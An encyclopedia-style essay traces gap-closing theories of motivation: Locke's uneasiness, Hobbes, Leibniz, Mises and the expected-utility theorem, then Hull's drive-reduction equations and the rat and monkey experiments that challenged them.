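# Drive-reduction, homeostatic and control-theoretic models of agency

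## Desire as uneasiness, and the expected-utility standard

Drive-reduction, homeostatic and control-theoretic models of agency explain an agent's actions by a gap between its present state and a target state. The gap produces the actions, which tend to close it. In the 1940s the American psychologist Clark Hull built a theory of animal behaviour on this pattern, with bodily need as the gap. Engineers use the pattern to keep aircraft level, and some neuroscientists apply it to the brain as a whole. Economists and decision theorists mostly start with an agent that ranks the possible outcomes, weighs each by its probability, and takes the option that comes out highest on average. It is not obvious how much the two accounts differ. An agent that closes a gap might also be maximising something, or it might be able to do without a final objective, meaning an aim held for its own sake to which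 its other aims are means.

In *Of Power* (Book II, chapter 21 of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*), Locke describes a drunkard who sees that his health is decaying and his estate wasting. He expects disgrace, disease and eventually being unable to afford even drink, and he may also be giving up the joys of another life. He admits that what he is losing is far greater than "the tickling of his palate with a glass of wine", and between drinking bouts he resolves to stop. Yet at the usual hour he misses his companions and thirsts for drink, and he goes to the tavern. He promises himself that this is the last time, but each visit strengthens the habit.

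The example goes against the maxim that the greater good determines the will. Locke believed all mankind accepted this maxim, and he had accepted it himself in print a few years earlier.

### Locke's change of mind

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke On Freedom* traces the change through the editions of Locke's *Essay*. In the first edition, of 1689, Locke held that the greater good always determines the will or, in his more careful statements, that the apparent greater good does. He took good to mean pleasure, or whatever brings pleasure and keeps off pain. Glauser explains in *Locke and the Problem of Weakness of the Will* that if someone judges X to be a greater good than Y, could act now for the sake of either, and is ready to act, the judgement itself causes the volition to pursue X. Such an agent is an expected-utility maximiser without the probabilities, and it can go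 wrong only by misjudging what is good.

In 1692 William Molyneux, a friend whom Locke had asked for comments, objected that this view creates a problem for blame. If every bad choice comes from a bad judgement, then all sins proceed from the understanding, and a man will be damned "because he understands no better than he does". Glauser doubts that the objection was as strong as it seemed, because Locke also held that we have a duty to look for the available evidence before we judge, which makes some ignorance culpable. Locke still took the objection seriously, and for the second edition, in 1694, he replaced eleven sections of the chapter with thirty-three. He wrote that "a very judicious friend" had suspected a mistake, and that he himself had traced it to the use of one seemingly harmless word in place of another.

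Locke's new answer is that some present uneasiness, usually the most pressing one, determines the will. On this uneasiness account, the greater good in view does not determine it. Uneasiness covers all pain of the body and all disquiet of the mind, and desire is the uneasiness of lacking some absent good. In the preceding chapter, *Of Modes of Pleasure and Pain*, Locke calls uneasiness the chief, and perhaps the only, spur to human industry. Where the absence of a good causes no discomfort, a person has at most a "bare velleity", a faint wish that leads to no effort. We keep doing what we are doing while we are satisfied with it, and change only when we are uneasy. A poor man may be convinced that plenty is better than poverty, but as long as he is content he will not act.

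Locke's account depends on a difference between pains and absent pleasures. Pain always brings a desire for relief exactly as strong as the pain, but a person can recognize that an absent pleasure is a great good and feel nothing at not having it. As Glauser reports the argument, there are infinite degrees of happiness that we do not possess, and we would be infinitely miserable if the lack of each one hurt in proportion. Locke's agent therefore has separate measures of how good it judges things to be and how strongly it desires them. The two agree about present pains but can differ over absent pleasures, and this difference explains the drunkard's trouble. Glauser thinks this is a fairly mild kind of irrationality, given how much of anyone's day is spent dealing with hunger, thirst, cold and tiredness.

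Locke supports the account with observation, using the cases of the drunkard and the contented pauper. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three further arguments. The first is that any pain spoils happiness, so getting rid of pain has to come first. The second is that an absent good does not exist yet and so cannot act on the mind, whereas uneasiness is already there. The third is that if the greater good moved us, everyone who believes in heaven would pursue it steadily, which people plainly do not.

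The argument from absence is weak, because the thought of an absent good is as present to the mind as any discomfort. Locke has to add that this thought cannot move us to act until desire joins it, which is the point in dispute. The argument from heaven is better, but the behavior it describes has another explanation. In *New Essays on Human Understanding*, a reply to Locke written in dialogue form in 1704, Leibniz suggests that many people who profess belief are not really convinced and are governed by a secret doubt. In modern terms, someone who gives heaven a low enough probability can rank it above everything else and still spend the evening drinking, so long as the value he puts on it is finite. Doubt is a less plausible explanation for the drunkard, who is sure that drinking harms his health and whose conduct changes with the hour while his beliefs stay the same.

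If the greater good does not move us by itself, Locke must explain how anyone comes to act for a distant one. He replies that the good must first become a source of uneasiness. By "due consideration", a person can raise a desire until it matches the worth of its object, and once he counts the object as a necessary part of his happiness, its absence begins to hurt. Practice and custom create this uneasiness more often than thinking does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke* retells one of his cases, in which an epicure cares only for food and drink until shame, or the wish to recommend himself to his mistress, makes him uneasy about his ignorance. He starts to study because of this uneasiness, without having heard any new argument for the value of knowledge.

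People usually feel several uneasinesses at once. Locke holds that the will is ordinarily determined by the most pressing of those the person judges removable at the time. Likelihood matters only because it rules out desires that seem hopeless. Any desire that seems feasible counts at full strength, since Locke's rule does not multiply a desire's strength by its chance of success.

The word "ordinarily" leaves room for an exception. Locke holds that in most cases the mind can stop before acting on any of its desires, examine their objects on all sides and weigh them against one another. He calls this power the source of all liberty, and it completes his answer to Molyneux. The drunkard is to blame for drinking before he has examined what he desires, even though he may not be to blame for his thirst.

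On Glauser's reading, suspension stops a desire from causing a volition but does not remove the desire. A man under torture cannot do even this much. When the pause ends, the strongest desire again determines what the agent does, and he can never choose to act on a weaker desire over a stronger one. Deliberation can only change the strengths of his desires during the pause, so that the one that ought to prevail does. Judgments of value therefore affect the behaviour of Locke's agent indirectly, by changing the strength of the discomforts that cause it.

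Scholars disagree over how much liberty, for Locke, depends on the power to suspend and examine one's desires. On the usual reading, an agent is free if he can do the act when he wills to do it and refrain when he wills to refrain, so a kleptomaniac may steal a necklace freely even though he could not have resisted the compulsion. Leisinger (2021), in *Liberty and Suspension in Locke's Essay*, argues that Locke also requires the agent's own judgement to determine his volition, and that the agent needs the power to suspend and examine for this.

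If only uneasiness makes us change course, then pausing to think must also be prompted by uneasiness. Leibniz made a similar point. He wrote that contrary inclinations can hold a desire back, but only if they are already in the soul, and that nobody in the grip of a strong passion can summon them at will. His remedy is to form habits of thought beforehand, so that the right distraction comes to mind when the passion arises. That seems right about drunkards, and it makes suspension look more like a further desire that a sensible person has cultivated in advance than a separate power.

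Locke holds that one constant aim, happiness, lies behind every particular uneasiness. Near the end of the chapter he writes that the general desire of happiness "operates constantly and invariably". He also believed in a true happiness, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects with a divine law and a day of judgement, and he wanted people to examine their desires by asking whether the things they desired were part of that happiness. His account of uneasiness therefore keeps a final objective but denies that this objective moves anyone directly.

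### Hobbes and desire without a last end

Thomas Hobbes had already gone further four decades before Locke's second edition. In *Of the Interior Beginnings of Voluntary Motions*, the sixth chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he builds the will out of small motions inside the body, which he calls "endeavour". Endeavour towards the thing that causes it is appetite, and endeavour away from something is aversion. When appetites and aversions about the same action alternate in the mind, the whole sequence is deliberation, and the will is the last appetite or aversion before the act. On this definition, beasts also deliberate and have wills. Hobbes rejects the scholastic definition of the will as a rational appetite because it would make voluntary action against reason impossible, so his account can also include the drunkard.

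Hobbes comes very near to Locke in one remark in the chapter. He lists the few appetites that people are born with, for food and for relieving the body, and adds that some of these are more properly called aversions "from somewhat they feel in their bodies". Desire in these cases is flight from a present discomfort. But he does not generalise the remark. Most appetites in his account are for particular things, and people learn them by trying the things out. He also gives foresight a larger role than Locke does, which brings his account of deliberation much closer to weighing outcomes than to relieving discomfort. The appetites that alternate in deliberation arise from foreseeing the act's good and bad consequences, along a chain whose end hardly anyone can see, and the person with the widest and surest view of those consequences deliberates best.

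Hobbes's account of happiness in this life follows from his physics. He defines felicity as continual success in getting what one desires from time to time. He argues that lasting tranquillity of mind is impossible for the living, because life is motion and can no more be without desire and fear than without sense. In *Of the Difference of Manners*, the eleventh chapter of *Leviathan*, he rejects the utmost aim and greatest good described by the old moral philosophers. He argues that a man whose desires have ended can no more live than one whose senses and imagination have stopped. Felicity is the progress of desire from one object to the next, and attaining the first is only the way to the second.

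In the same chapter, Hobbes claims that all mankind has a restless desire for power after power that ends only in death. The reason he gives is insecurity, though people often read the claim as being about greed. Even a man content with moderate power may need more to keep the means of living well that he already has. Kings, who have the most power, work to secure it through laws at home and wars abroad. Once they have done that, a new desire follows, perhaps for fame or ease.

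There are two patterns here, with different implications for whether an agent needs a fixed final objective. In one, reaching a target brings up a new one, and the series serves no single end (a formal model of this restlessness now exists, in which the target moves as the agent approaches it). In the other, the target stays fixed, and the agent keeps acting because it can never be sure of keeping what it has. Hobbes does not separate the two. He even states what looks like a constant aim when he says that the object of desire is to "assure forever the way of his future desire". A critic could call that a final end under another name. The fairest reply is probably that this aim has no content of its own, because it is an aim to protect one's ability to pursue whatever one turns out to want.

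### The balance of a clock

Leibniz admired Locke's treatment of uneasiness but revised it. He read it in French, where the translator had rendered "uneasiness" as *inquiétude* (disquiet) and apologised for the poor fit. Leibniz thought the French word described the facts better than the English one. If desire were actual suffering, he argued, we would be wretched whenever we looked forward to something good. He held that desire is a disposition to suffer, made of tiny perceptions we don't notice, and that it differs from suffering as a healthy appetite differs from the pain of hunger. Each small victory over one of these "semi-sufferings" gives a semi-pleasure, and enough of them add up to a pleasure we notice. Locke, as Roinila notes in *Leibniz on Hope*, thought the notion of an unconscious pain absurd. Leibniz's version no longer requires anyone to feel anything, which matters for any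 attempt to turn the theory into a mechanism.

He then compares our bodies to a clock, whose balance is called *Unruhe* in German, a word that also means disquiet. He says our bodies can never be perfectly at ease, because even if they were for a moment, some small change in the organs or the viscera would upset the balance and force the parts to make a tiny effort "to get back into the best state possible". He calls the resulting perpetual conflict the disquiet of our clock.

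The balance in a watch is a small wheel on a spiral spring. When the wheel turns away from its resting position, the spring pulls it back, the wheel overshoots, and the spring pulls it the other way. If the balance comes to rest, the watch has stopped. The balance is a very good picture of restlessness, but only partly right as a picture of a body restoring itself, because nothing in the watch detects that the wheel is out of place, and the mainspring keeps pushing it out of place to keep the watch running.

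Leibniz was trying to describe what is now called negative feedback, an arrangement in which a sensed deviation causes action that shrinks it. An ordinary toilet cistern works this way. Flushing lowers the water and the float resting on it, and the sinking float opens a valve. Water runs in and lifts the float until the valve closes. The water level at which it closes is the setpoint, the value that the arrangement restores, and the deviation is the distance between that level and the present one. If the cistern leaks, the same mechanism replaces the lost water without anyone having to know about the leak. The feedback is called "negative" because the action opposes the deviation. If the float were connected the wrong way round, rising water would open the valve further and the cistern would overflow.

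The uneasiness account can easily be read in these terms. Discomfort is the sensed deviation, ease is the setpoint, and action reduces the difference. A deviation-minimising agent is one whose choices we can explain as reducing one or more deviations. Unlike a cistern, Locke's agent has many deviations at once, and it acts on the largest that it thinks it can remove. Leibniz also objected to this rule. He pointed out that the most pressing disquiet may be stronger than each of the others singly but weaker than all of them together. For him, action is the resultant of every impulse, like the motion of a body on which several forces pull. A designer building an agent with several needs has to choose between letting the largest deviation take control and adding the deviations up.

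Leibniz also applied the clock comparison to happiness. He thought complete attainment would leave a creature "insensate and stupefied", so happiness must consist in uninterrupted progress towards greater goods, always accompanied by disquiet. Priarolo (2020), in *Un romantique avant la lettre*, connects Leibniz's rejection of happiness as tranquillity with his reworking of Locke's uneasiness. The resulting view resembles Hobbes's, except that Hobbes's succession of desires does not progress towards greater goods.

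### Mises: uneasiness with a ranking

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises combines the two pictures. His *Human Action* (1949) adopts the uneasiness account almost unchanged as the foundation of economics. Mises holds that uneasiness is always the incentive to act, and that a perfectly contented man would do nothing. To act, an agent must also be able to imagine a more satisfactory state and expect that its behaviour can bring that state about or at least relieve the discomfort. Mises thus makes Locke's proviso that the uneasiness be removable part of the definition of action. He also concludes that an almighty being would have removed its discontent long ago and would have no occasion to act.

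Mises also has a theory of preference, in which acting man ranks the states open to him and picks the highest he can get. The ranking is ordinal, meaning it gives the order of the states but not the distances between them, so on this view it makes no sense to say that someone values bread twice as much as beer. Mises saw no tension between this theory and his account of uneasiness, and on his terms there is none, since whatever a man chooses counts as what he expected would best relieve his uneasiness. But this removes, by definition rather than by observation, the gap Locke pointed out between what a man judges best and what moves him. For Mises, the drunkard who goes to the tavern has shown by going that he ranked the tavern first at that moment.

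Another limitation of a bare ranking is that it settles choices between certain outcomes but not between uncertain ones. Suppose someone ranks wine above beer and beer above water, and must choose between a beer and a coin toss for wine or water. The right choice depends on whether the gap between wine and beer is larger than the gap between beer and water, and an ordinal ranking does not contain that information.

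### Expected utility and what the theorem proves

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist from the same Viennese circles as Mises, showed how to get that information from choices between gambles. The proof appeared in the 1947 edition.

Suppose a friend offers you either £40 or a ticket that pays £100 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The ticket is worth £50 on average, but most people value the first £50 more than the second. Say you value £0, £40 and £100 at 0, 0.6 and 1. The expected utility of an option is the average of its outcome values, weighted by their probabilities. For the ticket this is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and for the sure £40 it is 0.6, so you take the £40. Someone who must pay a debt of exactly £100 tonight might value £40 at only 0.1, and for him the ticket has the higher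 expected utility, 0.5 against 0.1.

The question is where such numbers come from and whether an agent has to have any. The theorem starts only from preferences between lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. A sure thing counts as a lottery with one outcome. The version in current textbooks has four axioms.

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.
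- **Transitivity.** If the agent likes A at least as well as B, and B at least as well as C, then it likes A at least as well as C.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, then some probability p exists at which the agent is indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.
- **Independence.** Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged.

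Most of the later arguments about the theory depend on the independence axiom. You prefer the £40 to the ticket. Now your friend rolls a die after you choose. On a six you get an umbrella, whatever you chose, and on any other number you get what you chose. The axiom requires that you still choose the £40, because your choice makes no difference if the die shows a six.

According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if they have a utility representation, a fixed assignment u of numbers to outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The numbers are unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Replacing u with a·u + b, where a is greater than 0, does not change which lotteries the agent prefers, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit does not change which temperatures are higher.

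In outline, the proof assigns the best outcome, £100, a utility of 1 and the worst, £0, a utility of 0. By continuity, there is some chance of winning £100, and otherwise nothing, that the agent finds exactly as good as a sure £40. The utility of £40 is defined as that chance, so if the chance is 60 per cent, the utility is 0.6. The utility of every other outcome is defined in the same way. Independence then lets us replace each outcome in a complicated lottery with its equivalent gamble between £100 and nothing. After all the replacements, only a single overall chance of £100 remains, and it equals the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility, p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) and so on. Independence also implies that the agent prefers a higher chance of the best outcome to a lower one, so the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility.

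The theorem concerns only patterns of preference. It does not show that the agent calculates anything, or that utility is a feeling or a quantity in the head. It also does not restrict the shape of the utility function u, which may rise for ever, as it perhaps does for a miser with money, or peak at one value and fall on both sides, as with the temperature of a bath. For the bath, one could write u = −(x − s)², where x is the temperature and s the setpoint. An agent with that function maximises expected utility, and everything it does serves to reduce a deviation from the setpoint. So Locke's maxim that uneasiness moves us and the economists' maxim that we maximise utility do not contradict each other as they stand.

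A conflict can arise in the case of the drunkard, who ranks a sober evening above a drunken one in the morning and reverses the order by nightfall. Each ranking may satisfy all four axioms at the time he holds it, but no single assignment of numbers to "sober tonight" and "drunk tonight" fits both. A defender of the theory can repair this by describing the outcomes more finely, so that drinking while thirsty and drinking while not thirsty become different outcomes with different utilities. That is often reasonable, since a meal is worth more to a hungry man. But anyone who may redescribe outcomes without limit can fit a utility function to any behaviour, and then the claim that an agent maximises utility rules nothing out. The theorem has content only when somebody has fixed the list of outcomes beforehand, for reasons other than making the numbers fit.

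### Four questions for any such agent

The uneasiness account does not settle whether an agent's choices have a utility representation. As the drunkard's case shows, the representation must be over outcomes that could have been listed in advance. For an agent facing risk, we must check that its preferences satisfy independence as well as that it chooses consistently between sure things. Locke's rule uses probabilities only to rule out hopeless desires, so an agent that really followed it would treat a likely success and a barely feasible one alike. If a person would cross town for a drink as readily at a five per cent chance that the tavern is open as at a fifty per cent chance, it is hard to describe them as weighing outcomes by their probabilities.

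An agent can have a representation that nothing inside it resembles, so whether its mechanism compares expected values or only responds to a present error has to be investigated separately. Leibniz compared appetites to a falling stone, which takes the shortest way to the centre of the earth and smashes on rocks that it could have avoided with some foresight and a means of steering. Reason, in his account, opposes appetite with images of greater goods and evils to come. The stone and a planner take the same path when nothing is in the way, so an observer can tell them apart only when there is an obstacle. The cistern is like the stone because it refills after a flush but would not store extra water in response to a notice that the mains will be off tomorrow.

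The cistern and Mises's contented man can both reach a state in which they have no reason to act. Locke allows for such a state in principle, though he expected hunger, cold and weariness to return too regularly for anyone to stay in it long, and Hobbes thought people reached it only in death. Whether an agent can reach it depends largely on whether its goal is satiable, meaning that it can be fully met, after which more of the same adds nothing or does harm. A full stomach is a satiable goal, but Hobbes's security is not, because there is always some further danger to guard against. A maximiser can have such a state too, if its utility function has a peak and it knows that it has reached the peak and will stay there, since it could then stop acting.

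A plumber sets the target water level in a cistern by bending the arm of the float, and the cistern cannot change it. People's targets come from several sources and can shift. Nature supplies hunger and thirst. Fashion, example and education supply what Locke called the itch after honour, power or riches, which he counted among the "fantastical" uneasinesses. People can also change their own targets, as the epicure did without quite meaning to. Locke kept the desire for happiness as a final objective behind these shifting targets. Hobbes rejected even this final objective, but still described a creature that acts without pause until it dies.

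## Hull's hungry rat: drive reduction and the experiments against it

A rat that has gone a day without food runs faster towards a meal than one that ate an hour ago, and it keeps pressing a lever for longer after the lever stops delivering food. In *Principles of Behavior* (1943), Clark Hull tried to explain facts like these using equations with no terms for feelings or purposes. He replaced Locke's uneasiness with bodily need, and added that relief from the need makes an animal more likely to repeat whatever it was doing just before the relief came.

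Hull treated his equations as provisional. In *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries* (1949), he restated the system with eighteen postulates instead of sixteen, admitted that part of one original postulate was wrong, and expected to have to revise the rest. Psychologists took the theory seriously for a long time, though a good deal of the experimental work it led to went against it. In his 1961 textbook, *The Motivation of Behavior*, Brown still thought it was probably the most useful theory of motivation available, and he knew of no other that had led to so many experiments.

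### From need to habit

The chain of causes begins with a need, such as a shortage of food or an injury. According to the summary of the theory in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958), the need makes receptors send a massive discharge into the central nervous system, and this discharge is the drive. The drive energises useful and useless responses equally, so hunger by itself makes a rat active but doesn't direct what it does.

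Some of the direction is inborn. Hull assumed that animals come into the world with responses that are more likely to end a need than movements picked at random. Learning supplies the rest. When an animal responds to some stimulus, and the discharge that belongs to a need falls soon afterwards, the connection between that stimulus and that response becomes a little stronger. This strengthening is reinforcement, and the accumulated strength of the connection is the habit strength, H. In the 1949 version it grows with the number of reinforcements, N:

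H = 1 − 10^(−aN)

The constant a sets the speed of learning. If a is 0.03, H reaches 0.5 after ten reinforcements, 0.75 after twenty and about 0.87 after thirty, so every ten reinforcements halve the remaining distance to 1.

Drive, D, and habit then combine into the reaction potential, E, which is the strength of the rat's tendency to make the response here and now:

E = D × H

When two responses are incompatible, the rat makes the one with the higher reaction potential at that moment, provided it exceeds a threshold.

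Suppose a rat has earned food twenty times by pressing a lever and ten times by pulling a chain, so that the habits have strengths of 0.75 and 0.5. Let the drive be 20 after three hours without food and 60 after 22 hours, on an arbitrary scale, and let the threshold be 12. After three hours the lever has a reaction potential of 15 and the chain 10, so the rat presses the lever. After 22 hours the potentials are 45 and 30, so the rat presses the lever harder and sooner, and it would now pull the chain if someone removed the lever. Straight after a meal, when the drive is perhaps 10, the lever's potential of 7.5 is below the threshold and the rat does neither.

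Multiplying both habits by the same drive can't change which is larger, so in this simple case habit determines what the rat does, and drive determines only whether it acts and how hard. But Hull also assumed that each need has a characteristic internal stimulus, so a rat can learn different habits for hunger and thirst. He further assumed that reaction potentials fluctuate randomly from moment to moment. A hungrier rat should therefore choose more consistently, because fluctuations that often reverse a lead of 5 will seldom reverse a lead of 15.

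Hull based the multiplication on two experiments on lever-pressing, by S. B. Williams in 1938 and C. T. Perin in 1942. They trained rats that had gone about 23 hours without food, giving different groups from 5 to 90 rewarded presses. They then stopped rewarding the presses and counted how many more times each rat pressed before it gave up. Williams tested his rats 22 hours after their last meal, and Perin tested the comparable groups after three hours. The hungrier rats pressed more, and the difference grew with the amount of training, as multiplication predicts. In the example above, going from three hours to 22 adds 20 points to the weaker habit and 30 to the stronger one. If drive and habit were added together instead, hunger would add the same amount to both. The experiments give Hull only weak support, because the comparison is between two experiments by different people, and the number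 of presses before a rat gives up is only an indirect measure of reaction potential.

The book was also vague about how drive depends on hunger. A footnote in *Eating and drinking as a function of maintenance schedule* says Hull stated the relation "somewhat casually" and left the details to later experiments. By 1949 he had a curve, taken largely from H. G. Yamaguchi's doctoral thesis. On this curve, drive rises roughly in a straight line for the first three hours without food, levels off abruptly, climbs again to a peak at about 59 hours, and then sinks to the reaction threshold at around 100 hours. Hull explains the fall by multiplying an underlying drive, which keeps growing, by a second factor for the animal's increasing weakness, so a rat needs food more at 90 hours than at 59 but does less to get it.

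So the need and the drive can move in opposite directions, and it matters which of them has to fall for learning to happen. A person breathing carbon monoxide needs oxygen badly but has no urge to do anything about it, and a painkiller taken for a bad tooth reduces the stimulus without repairing the damage. Gondra, who studied Hull's notebooks and unpublished manuscripts at Yale, found that in 1943 Hull wavered between need and drive. By 1949 Hull had settled on the stimulus, and defined reinforcement as a fall in the receptor discharge, whatever happened to the tissues.

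### What remains of Locke's uneasiness

Hull keeps much of the uneasiness account. A present state moves the animal, and future goods influence it only through habits that past relief has built. A rat without drive does nothing, like Locke's contented pauper. Hull's treatment of simultaneous needs falls between Locke's and Leibniz's. He held that some drives partly energise habits learned under others, so thirst can strengthen a response that the rat learned when hungry. The drives' energies combine, as Leibniz thought impulses did, but the rat makes only the strongest of the competing responses.

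Hull's theory also allows for learned discomforts, like the shame that drove the epicure to his books. In his account of secondary motivation, a neutral stimulus that regularly accompanies a drive and then its sudden reduction can come to arouse a drive itself. Neal Miller, Hull's colleague at Yale, gave the best-known demonstration in 1948. He shocked rats in a white compartment and let them escape into a black one. Afterwards, without further shocks, the rats learned to turn a small wheel to get out of the white compartment. They had acquired a new discomfort, and they could learn a new action by relieving it.

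Hull drops felt experience from the theory. Leibniz had already argued that most disquiet is too slight to notice, and Hull requires only a discharge that an experimenter could in principle measure. Hull also drops deliberation. Unlike Locke's agent, his rat doesn't judge which discomforts it can remove, and has to learn from repeated unrewarded presses.

Hull's closest equivalent to Locke's power of suspension is inhibition. Every response leaves behind a small "negative drive" against repeating it, which fades with rest. Stimuli present when the rat stops can become signals for stopping, so part of the inhibition lasts. Inhibition can halt a rat, but it works like fatigue and involves no examination of whether the response was a good idea. Hull's equations therefore account rather well for the evenings of Locke's drunkard, when thirst multiplies a habit that drink has reinforced many times,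 but not for his recognition in the morning that he ought to stop.

### Milk with and without the mouth

Hull's boldest claim is that food rewards a hungry rat because it lowers a drive, and that the pleasure of eating has no part in it. In the 1950s Miller tested the strong form of this idea, that only drive reduction makes reaching a goal reinforcing. *Neuroscience*, a page on his career, describes one test in which he put food directly into the stomach, so that taste could not be the reward.

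Miller and Marion Kessen published the main experiment in 1952. They fitted rats with stomach tubes and trained the hungry animals in a T-shaped maze. One group received milk through the tube for turning to the correct side and salt water for turning to the wrong side. These rats learned to choose the correct side, although they never tasted the milk. A second group drank the milk normally and learned faster.

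Hull's theory can explain the faster learning, even though the two groups differed only in how they received the same milk, because milk reduces hunger more when rats drink it. Miller's laboratory had measured hunger separately. M. Kohn gave rats 14 cubic centimetres of enriched milk by mouth, the same amount by tube, or the same amount of salt water by tube, and then recorded how fast they worked for food. Milk by tube reduced their hunger, and milk by mouth reduced it more. A second experiment measured hunger by how much milk the rats drank in ten minutes and gave the same order. This is the theory at its best, because an independent measurement of drive predicted which reward was stronger. But the result supports reduction of drive, rather than need, as the source of reward, because the nourishment was equal. It also does not rule out that the taste of milk was a further reward.

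Later work found that food delivered straight to the stomach can teach rats a preference but does not always keep them working for more. Sclafani (2016), in *Ingestive Classics*, highlights a neglected 1968 experiment in which Garvin Holman let hungry rats drink a flavoured saccharin solution for five minutes and then infused a nutritious diet into their stomachs. The rats came to prefer that flavour to another. In another study Sclafani discusses, however, rats pressed a bar for infusions less and less over nine sessions.

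### Sweet water, puzzles and a window

If nourishment without taste is rewarding, taste without nourishment might be too. In 1950, Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby showed that hungry rats would learn a maze to get saccharin, which is sweet but passes through the body chemically unchanged.

A defender of Hull can answer that sweetness is an acquired reward. Nearly everything sweet a rat has swallowed, starting with its mother's milk, was also nourishing, so the taste could have become rewarding through its association with the relief of hunger that followed. Hull's theory allowed for this, and he called it secondary reinforcement. But an acquired reward should fade once the relief stops coming, and Sheffield and Roby's rats did not tire of saccharin while they were hungry. In a later experiment, rats that had saccharin for 165 days in a row preferred it as much at the end as at the beginning.

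More recent evidence partly supports Hull. Beeler, McCutcheon and colleagues (2012), in *Taste uncoupled from nutrition fails to sustain the reinforcing properties of food*, separated taste from calories and found that taste alone was enough for rodents to prefer a solution and drink more of it. But taste without calories was much less reinforcing, and the animals did not work harder for it over time as they did for sugar. Sweetness seems to be a reward in its own right, but a weak one without calories. These results are compatible with a theory in which drive reduction matters a great deal, but not with Miller's strong form of it.

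Sheffield and two colleagues extended the case against drive reduction to sexual behavior in 1951. They let male rats mount a receptive female but separated the pair before the male ejaculated, which should, if anything, have increased the drive. The males still learned to run to the female, and ran faster as training went on.

Monkeys posed a different problem for drive reduction, because they worked without any apparent bodily need. In 1950 Harry Harlow and his colleagues at Wisconsin reported putting a simple mechanical puzzle into the cages of rhesus monkeys. To open it, a monkey had to pull out a pin, undo a hook and lift a hinged cover, and there was nothing underneath. The monkeys opened it anyway and got better at it over about two weeks. When the experimenters later hid food in the puzzle, the monkeys did worse.

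Robert Butler, also at Wisconsin, shut monkeys in a closed box with two small doors of different colours. A monkey that pushed the door of the right colour could look out at the laboratory for thirty seconds, and the monkeys learned to choose the right colour for this reward alone. A toy train was a strong incentive to look and a bowl of fruit a weaker one, according to Macmillan's *Brain Maintenance*, a textbook figure based on a 1954 paper by Butler and Harlow.

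### Rats that stimulated their own brains

The experiments that most affected the theory began by accident at McGill University in Montreal. James Olds and Peter Milner were passing small electric currents through rats' brains when they noticed that one rat behaved as if it wanted more. *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions* (Olds and Milner, 1954) describes experiments in which rats could switch on the current themselves by pressing a lever. Four rats had electrodes in the septal area, near the front of the brain. According to SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954) Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation*, these rats spent 75 to 92 per cent of the time responding when the lever delivered current, and 6 to 21 per cent when it did not.

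Olds described the method and results more fully four years later. A rat in a small box could step on a pedal to receive a shock to the brain lasting at most half a second. It got no other reward, and no shocks except those it caused. With the current off, rats stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because it lay in front of the only opening, and at most five times an hour after that. With the current on and the electrode in a rewarding place, they pressed it at least 200 times an hour, and as many as 7,000.

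Rats also sought brain stimulation outside the cramped box, so their behavior was not a compulsion that depended on it. Olds had hungry rats run a maze, one group for food and the other for brain stimulation. The stimulation group learned almost as fast and ended up running as fast. On their first run of each day, before any current that day could have made them want more, these rats took over 100 seconds on the first day, then 50, 30 and finally 12. In another apparatus, rats had to cross an electrified floor to reach the next few pulses of stimulation. Well-fed rats tolerated far more pain for brain stimulation than rats deprived of food for 24 hours tolerated for food.

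In Hull's theory, reward is a fall in stimulation, but here stimulation itself was the reward. Olds placed 76 electrodes, trying for a random sample of points in the midbrain and forebrain. Stimulation affected the rats' motivation at 47 of them. At 36, the rats came back for more, and at 11 they avoided the pedal. The current went on and off in the same way at all the sites, so even if the end of each pulse brought relief, as a defender of Hull might argue, that can't explain why some sites were rewarding and others punishing. Olds concluded that the brain has separate mechanisms for reward and punishment, much as older hedonists had thought that we pursue pleasure as well as avoid pain.

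Miller's own laboratory then found perhaps the hardest result for the theory to explain. Some electrical stimulation makes a rat behave as if it is hungry, and the Society for Neuroscience's *Neal Elgar Miller* records that his rats would work to receive it. If hunger is a drive and reward is the removal of a drive, the rats should work to avoid this stimulation.

### Two attempts to save the theory

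Miller also had a broader theory, which he and John Dollard had set out in 1941. They defined a drive as any stimulus strong enough to make an animal act, whether or not it came from a bodily need. Reward is then a reduction in strong stimulation of any kind. This explains why a rat will learn to turn off a loud noise or escape from a white box, and it fits the stomach experiments well. It could even explain why saccharin is rewarding, if a sweet taste briefly reduces hunger as milk in the mouth does. An experimenter can test whether it does by measuring hunger as Kohn did.

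Whether the proposal succeeds depends on such checks. To explain the behavior of Harlow's and Butler's monkeys, a defender has to suppose that a dull cage produces a strong stimulus, boredom, and that a view of the laboratory reduces it. If the only evidence for the boredom is that the monkey opens the door, the explanation is empty, because anyone can invent a drive for each thing an animal does. Harlow came close to this when he explained the puzzle-solving by a "manipulation drive". The boredom explanation can be tested if boredom depends on something measurable, and Butler later found that monkeys worked harder for a view after some hours without one, so a boredom drive may be defensible. I find it harder to see how any version of the proposal explains the brain stimulation results. A defender would have to claim that each of thousands of pulses an hour removed some strong stimulus that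 nobody has detected.

The second repair came from Hull himself. In 1942 Leo Crespi had shown that rats used to a large reward slow down within a few trials when the reward shrinks, and speed up as quickly when it grows. Habit strength builds gradually and can't drop overnight, so Hull added a separate incentive term, K, which rises with the weight of the food, at a diminishing rate. He also added V for the intensity of the stimulus and J for the delay before the reward:

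E = D × V × K × J × H

If V and J are both 1, a rat with a drive of 60 and a habit of 0.75 has a reaction potential of 40.5 when K is 0.9 and 13.5 when K is 0.3. K has empirical content because the experimenter weighs the food before seeing what the rat does. But including K means accepting that something about the goal pulls the animal, in addition to the need that pushes it.

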